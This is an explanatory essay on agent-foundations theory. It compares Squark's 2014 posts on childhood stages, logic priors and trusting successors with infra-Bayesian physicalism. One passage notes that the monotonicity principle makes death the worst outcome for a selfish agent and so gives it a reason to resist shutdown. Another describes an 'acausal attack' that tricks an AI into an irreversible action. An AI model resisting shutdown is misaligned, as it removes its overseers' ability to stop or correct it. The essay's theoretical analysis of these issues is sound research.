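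The remedy relies on the sensitivity to the prior that childhood is supposed to reduce. If the virtual world contains evidence of the real one, a child that learns well will find it, and the bias in its prior will gradually have less effect. The bias is reliable only if the child's inputs would be the same whether or not there was a world outside. This is the case in the counterexample above, where the prior still determines what the agent believes after childhood.

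None of this makes the adult program safe, because using the design in the real world requires running it on a machine with outputs.

### A stage before childhood

Squark pointed out at the end of the post that a bad "logic prior" could also bias the score, much as a bad prior over universes does. A logic prior is the set of degrees of belief that one gives to mathematical statements before working them out. The metric's logical probabilities depend on it if they reflect a limited amount of reasoning.

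To deal with this, Squark proposed a third stage called the "fetus". It would receive no external inputs and would build an understanding of mathematics, as the child does for physics. Squark promised details in later posts. *Logical thermodynamics*, which Squark posted six days later, takes up the same kind of uncertainty but doesn't mention the fetus.

That post is an attempt to improve on evidence logic, which Squark had suggested for the metric. Evidence logic does not assign indefinite probabilities to claims such as those about "the zillionth digit of pi", which has a definite value that nobody has computed. Squark also saw no reason why it would satisfy the basic probability rule P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ).

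The new method considers every assignment of probabilities that obeys this rule. The more an assignment conflicts with the available proofs, the higher its "energy" E. The method averages over all the assignments, weighting each by e^(−E/T), where T is analogous to temperature in physics. At a low T, the assignments that fit the proofs best dominate the average. At a higher T, a sentence whose only proof is very long gets a probability near one half, because long proofs contribute little to the energy. Squark called the construction "merely a sketch" and had not shown that the average is well defined.

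### Trusting a successor

Squark's direct sequel to the childhood post dealt with the Löbian obstacle, the fact that a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness. By Löb's theorem, such a system can prove "if there is a proof of sentence s, then s is true" only when it can prove s itself.

*Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* illustrates the difficulty with the example of Lucy, an AI that acts only when it can prove that an action is good. Lucy is considering becoming an improved version, Lucy2. It cannot predict everything Lucy2 will do, so it wants to argue that Lucy2 will act only on proofs and that whatever Lucy2 proves is true. If both use the same formal system, Lucy cannot prove that Lucy2's proofs lead only to true conclusions. It could accept a successor with a weaker system, but then each generation would be weaker than the last.

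One reader asked why Lucy can't assume that it is sane, as humans do. Squark answered that Löb's theorem rules this out for an agent that reasons in formal logic. This matters because the metric evaluates programs by counting proofs. If a program decides by searching for proofs in the same system, there can be no general proof that it is trustworthy, so it may get a low score despite being capable.

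The sequel adapts Benja's method of parametric polymorphism. It adds an unspecified number κ to the formal system. An agent must prove that its action is safe for κ steps, and since it can't prove any upper limit on κ, the action must in effect be safe indefinitely. If κ is above 0 and the system proves a statement, the agent may accept the statement with κ − 1 in place of κ. This weaker form of trust in the system's proofs avoids the contradiction.

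In Squark's version, the agent can ask a black box whether κ is greater than any given number, and the box always answers yes. Squark gave a proof that such an agent may build a successor of the same kind, which may build another, and so on. But every agent in the chain believes that κ is finite and so expects the chain to end. Squark tried to remove this false belief by replacing κ with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, but later withdrew the attempt. The proof requires subtracting 1 from κ, and some infinite ordinals have no predecessor.

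The user So8res suspected that the version with finite numbers was vulnerable to the procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves a task to its successor and the task never gets done. Squark agreed, but said the problem does not arise for goals whose failure would be apparent after a finite time. While answering So8res's questions, Squark also found that a condition in the original proof was incomplete.

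The two-machine metric received less scrutiny, apart from the request for a worked calculation. Another reader found the series hard to follow and advised Squark to post accessible summaries on LessWrong and keep the technical details elsewhere. So8res was encouraging about the work on successors but had not yet found time to go back through the earlier posts and understand their motivation.

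## How does the proposal relate to infra-Bayesian physicalism?

In late 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (IBP), a theory with much the same aim as Squark's proposal. In IBP, an agent describes the whole universe from the outside and then works out where this universe runs the agent's own program. Like Squark's metric, IBP scores an agent's source code by what follows from running it in a physical universe, but it lacks the childhood stage of Squark's design.

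The similarities raise the question of whether Squark is an earlier username of Kosoy's. The IBP article doesn't mention Squark or the childhood post in its text or footnotes, so it doesn't settle this. In episode 14 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy gave Orseau and Ring's work as an example of an earlier attempt at the problem, and said it "did not really take off". Squark had started from the same work in 2013. Kosoy was also working on the subject before IBP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced a paper of hers on issues in naturalized induction in a blog post (MIRI, 2018). Even if Squark and Kosoy are the same person, the IBP article doesn't credit the 2014 posts, so the case for calling the childhood post a precursor of IBP rests on their similar aims and construction.

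### The cost of bridge rules

A Cartesian agent has to predict its own observations, so its hypotheses need bridge rules as well as the laws of physics, for example to translate quantum fields into the pixels of its camera. Kosoy and Appel expect these rules to take more bits to describe than the laws of physics do. An agent that favours short hypotheses then starts out believing it is about as likely to be a random clump of dust in space as a robot, because locating either one takes about as many bits.

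One reply is that this matters little to Solomonoff induction, because its total error grows only in proportion to the extra bits. Practical learners may do much worse. For example, the number of tries an agent needs to guess a password grows exponentially with the password's length, although each extra digit adds only a few bits to the description of the agent's world.

Bridge rules also make a Cartesian agent vulnerable to what the article calls an acausal attack. Suppose engineers deploy a Cartesian AI called Kappa, and a hypothetical universe contains a superintelligent agent called Mu that wants to influence ours. Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings in a way that makes the simulated observations very easy to locate. The hypothesis that Kappa is in the simulation then needs a shorter bridge rule than the true hypothesis does, so Kappa becomes almost certain of it. At a moment Mu chooses,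 the simulation departs from reality in a way that leads Kappa to take an irreversible action that benefits Mu. Mu never sends a signal, and the attack works only if Kappa understands hypothetical universes well enough to predict what Mu wants.

IBP removes the bridge rules from the hypotheses. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the agent knows its own source code and searches a hypothetical universe for places where this code is running. The agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. If the code doesn't run anywhere in a universe, the agent can more or less ignore that universe. This also lets the agent use theories of its own origin, such as evolution, because a hypothesis that makes the agent's existence likely has more influence on its choices. Acausal attacks remain possible, but the false hypothesis no longer has an overwhelming advantage in simplicity.

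Squark's physical universe doesn't need a bridge rule either, because the robot's code affects the score only through proofs about that universe's utility. IBP replaces these proofs with a defined operation, the bridge transform.

### Which programs does a universe run?

Each IBP hypothesis has its own set Φ of possible physical states, which can consist of atoms in one hypothesis and quantum fields in another. All hypotheses share a set Γ of computational universes. Each element of Γ lists an output for every program under consideration, and most of these lists contain errors. For example, 7 × 9 may be 63 in one element and 42 in another. The hypothesis itself, Θ, is a joint belief about Γ and Φ, so it describes how physical states depend on program outputs.

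This belief is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable distribution in the set. The set represents Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no single probability to assign. Kosoy and Filan discussed a sequence in which the even-numbered bits follow a rule and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent can describe. An ordinary Bayesian agent that treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses may fail to learn even the rule for the even bits, because its errors on the odd bits distort its comparison of hypotheses. With a set of distributions, the agent can learn the rule without assigning a single probability to the odd bits. An agent inside the universe always faces a similar problem, because it can't contain a full description of a world larger than itself.

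The bridge transform needs Knightian uncertainty for another reason. Roughly, it counts a program as running in a universe if the physics would have to differ if the program's output were different. If the agent had a single distribution over outputs and physical states, changing the output would generally conflict with that distribution, so nearly every program would count as running.

The transform extends Θ to triples (y, α, x):

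- y is the element of Γ with the true outputs.
- x is the physical state.
- α is the set of computational universes that the physical world doesn't distinguish from y.

If every element of α gives the same output for a program, the universe runs that program. If 7 × 9 is 16 in one element and 42 in another, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer, so no working calculator has computed it.

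A distribution over triples belongs to the transform if y always lies in α and the distribution passes a substitution test. For any rule s that replaces each y with another element s(y), what remains after discarding the cases where s(y) falls outside α must be compatible with Θ. IBP permits this discarding because its probabilities can add up to less than 1. Under this test, the outputs can change freely as long as the facts that physics reveals about them stay the same.

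The simplest example has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and two physical states, A and B. The agent is completely uncertain about the output. With numbers chosen for illustration, the probabilities are:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Common to both | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The total variation distance between the first two rows is half the sum of their absolute differences, (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. The rows have the other 0.5 in common. In this common part, the physics is the same whatever the output, so the universe need not run the program. Outside it, an output of 0 always goes with state A and an output of 1 with state B. The output can therefore be determined from the state, so the universe must run the program.

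The probability that the program isn't running is therefore at most 0.5, or in general at most 1 minus the distance. This is only an upper limit because a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on the program. A hypothesis can therefore imply that a program is running, but never that it isn't.

### Scoring source code

The closest parallel to Squark's metric is the article's Definition 1.6, the physicalist intelligence of a program G:

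g(G) = −log Pr[ L(π) ≤ L(G*) ]

Here G* is the policy that G implements, L is the expected loss of a policy under the prior, and π is a policy drawn at random from a chosen baseline. The score g measures how rarely a random policy does at least as well as G. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,024 and the logarithm has base 2, g is 10 bits.

Both scores depend on a prior and a goal, but Squark's is an average utility and g is a ranking against the baseline. Halving every utility would halve Squark's score, but g stays the same if every loss is halved.

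Unlike Squark's metric, Definition 1.6 sets no limit on speed or memory. Kosoy and Appel expect one can prove that agents with arbitrarily high g exist, because a program can read its own source code and search policies by brute force. But there is no obvious physicalist version of AIXI, since g cannot be infinite and is undefined for uncomputable agents.

### Counterfactuals and memory

Both theories need to define what would follow if the agent behaved differently. Squark uses a supposition that may be false, so the result depends on which proofs are shortest. IBP starts from Knightian uncertainty about the agent's own policy, so a hypothesis can allow every policy. To evaluate a policy, IBP keeps only the cases consistent with it. If a hypothesis excluded that policy from the start, no probability would remain after this step, so the policy would have no loss and look perfect.

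IBP differs from UDT in which copies of itself an agent must take into account. Suppose someone runs a copy of a robot's program with a false memory of having opened a gate, which the program would never have done. Under UDT, the robot has to consider what this copy does next, because UDT fixes the agent's behaviour on every possible input. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a history counts only if the universe ran the program at each earlier step and the program chose the recorded actions, so this copy doesn't count. Kosoy and Appel exclude such copies on the grounds that an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. They call their definition tentative because only one result so far supports it.

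Squark's supposition has no such exception. It is about the program in the template memory, and all of that program's consequences in the physical universe count, including those that come about through deceived copies.

The theories also assume that different parts of the hardware are reliable. Squark assumes that both machines follow their rules, though only in the Platonic universe. In IBP, the robot's body is another part of the world, but the agent knows its source code and has access to a computer that can run programs. The agent is responsible only for histories in which this computer has worked correctly. It can learn programs' outputs by running them, whereas Squark's proposal assigns probabilities to unknown outputs by weighing proofs. Kosoy told Filan that physicalism takes its account of logical uncertainty from infra-Bayesianism and adds nothing to the theory itself.

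### What can the agent value?

Squark's utility function takes the whole physical universe as input, whereas an IBP agent's loss function depends only on which computations the universe runs and their outputs. Kosoy and Appel chose this loss function because different hypotheses describe the physical world in different terms. An agent that wants paperclips might discover that the universe consists of quantum fields. It would then need a rule for finding paperclips in those fields, which would be another bridge rule.

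Both theories use the Game of Life as an example. Squark decodes every universe as a history of the grid, while IBP checks whether the universe runs the computations that take the grid from one step to the next. Under IBP, a region of the grid's history counts if it includes all the earlier cells it depends on and the universe runs the steps between them. So a universe like ours, in which a laptop runs Life, would count under IBP, but under Squark's scheme it would count only if its raw sequence happened to decode into cells that obey the rules.

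### Can a Cartesian agent become a physicalist?

An IBP agent considers physicalist hypotheses from the start, so it needs no separate stage to prepare a physicalist successor. But it still needs a prior, and Kosoy and Appel left defining a natural Solomonoff-style prior for future work. They also had no theorem showing that their agents learn well, so IBP doesn't supply the one Squark's proposal lacks. They expected such a theorem to hold if an experiment could reveal the true hypothesis with little loss, which resembles the condition under which childhood helps.

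However, it can represent an ordinary Cartesian environment. Γ becomes the set of the agent's possible policies, and Φ becomes the set of complete histories of actions and observations. The hypothesis combines total uncertainty about the policy with the environment's usual probabilities for each policy. Under the bridge transform, the universe runs the agent's program on exactly the histories that occur, and every policy has the same loss as in the Cartesian model.

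The translation assumes that nothing simulates the agent in situations that do not arise. If a predictor runs such a simulation, a selfish IBP agent treats the simulated experience as one it really has, and the two losses can differ. The translation applies to the 2014 child if nothing else runs its code, because the child's history consists of its observations and one action, delivering the template.

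Kosoy and Appel argue that AIXI cannot simply learn to be a physicalist, even though its prior includes every computable hypothesis, because a physicalist prior expressed in Cartesian terms has to contain the agent's source code, which AIXI doesn't have. For agents that do have source code, the prior weight of physicalism falls as intelligence rises. If the baseline favours simple policies, a random draw produces the agent's own policy with a probability of about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the policy's shortest description. Such a draw does as well as the agent, so the agent's intelligence g cannot be much larger than K. An agent with a g of 1,000 bits therefore needs at least about 1,000 bits of source code, and physicalism starts with a weight of about 2^(−1,000) or less. The same argument works in reverse, so intelligent physicalist agents give Cartesian dualism a very low prior.

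This argument concerns an agent that starts with Cartesian beliefs and has to learn from its observations that it is physical. It doesn't apply directly to Squark's child, whose score already averages over physical universes in which the adult machine can break. A child program therefore gets credit for a robust adult without having to discover physicalism first.

The added complexity of bridge rules returns in the Platonic universe. The hypothesis HX has to generate the complete record of both machines, including every camera image. If it simulates a world, it also needs a rule for turning that world into inputs. The towel-over-the-camera problem also returns, because a black image is a simple event in this record. The image affects the score only through physical universes that share the relevant computations, and the prior over those universes doesn't treat cameras specially. That should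 limit the effect, but Squark gave no bound on it.

### Worlds worse than nothing

The 2021 version of IBP cannot treat any universe as worse than an empty one, because a hypothesis can never rule out that a program is running. Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 5 to a universe that runs nothing and a loss of 10 to one that runs a program in which someone suffers. If the agent considers the empty universe possible, it must also allow that the program might be running unnoticed. The agent plans for the worst case, so it also gives the empty universe a loss of 10.

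The resulting restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, is that running more programs can never increase the loss. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down. Creating another copy of the agent can never be bad, and only the best-off copy matters under the article's loss function for selfish agents.

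People can easily imagine worlds they consider worse than nothing. In a later comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. The article suggests that humans may not be consistent physicalists, since evolution gave them no reason to be. Or an agent may never be certain that death ends its experience, so a preference for death could reflect a belief in some kind of afterlife. Kosoy and Appel also argue that the practical harm might be small. An AI with this restriction would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after something had already gone terribly wrong. Squark's utility function has no such restriction, so it can rank a universe full of suffering below an empty one.

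In 2025, a "conservative" version of the bridge transform removed the restriction from IBP. It starts with the distributions in which the universe runs as little computation as the hypothesis allows, then adds whatever the substitution test requires. In the example with one program, the original transform allows any probability from 0.5 to 1 that the program runs. The conservative version fixes this probability at 0.5, so a hypothesis can imply that a program isn't running.

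Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021, but worried that it would interfere with learning. More information should only narrow down the possibilities, but under the conservative transform it can add new ones. Suppose there is only one possible physical state and the agent knows nothing about a program's output. The physics doesn't depend on the output, so the program doesn't count as running. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, there is no other output to compare it with, so the program can now count as running, a possibility the transform had previously ruled out. The 2025 version still lacked proofs that physicalist agents can learn.

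### Embedded versions of AIXI

Other researchers have modified AIXI to address the problem. Wyeth and Hutter's variant and the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predict their own actions as well as their percepts, so they can be uncertain about their own behaviour and learn about it, which AIXI cannot do. But their hypotheses generate a history of actions and percepts, so a hypothesis about the physical world still needs bridge rules to produce that history.
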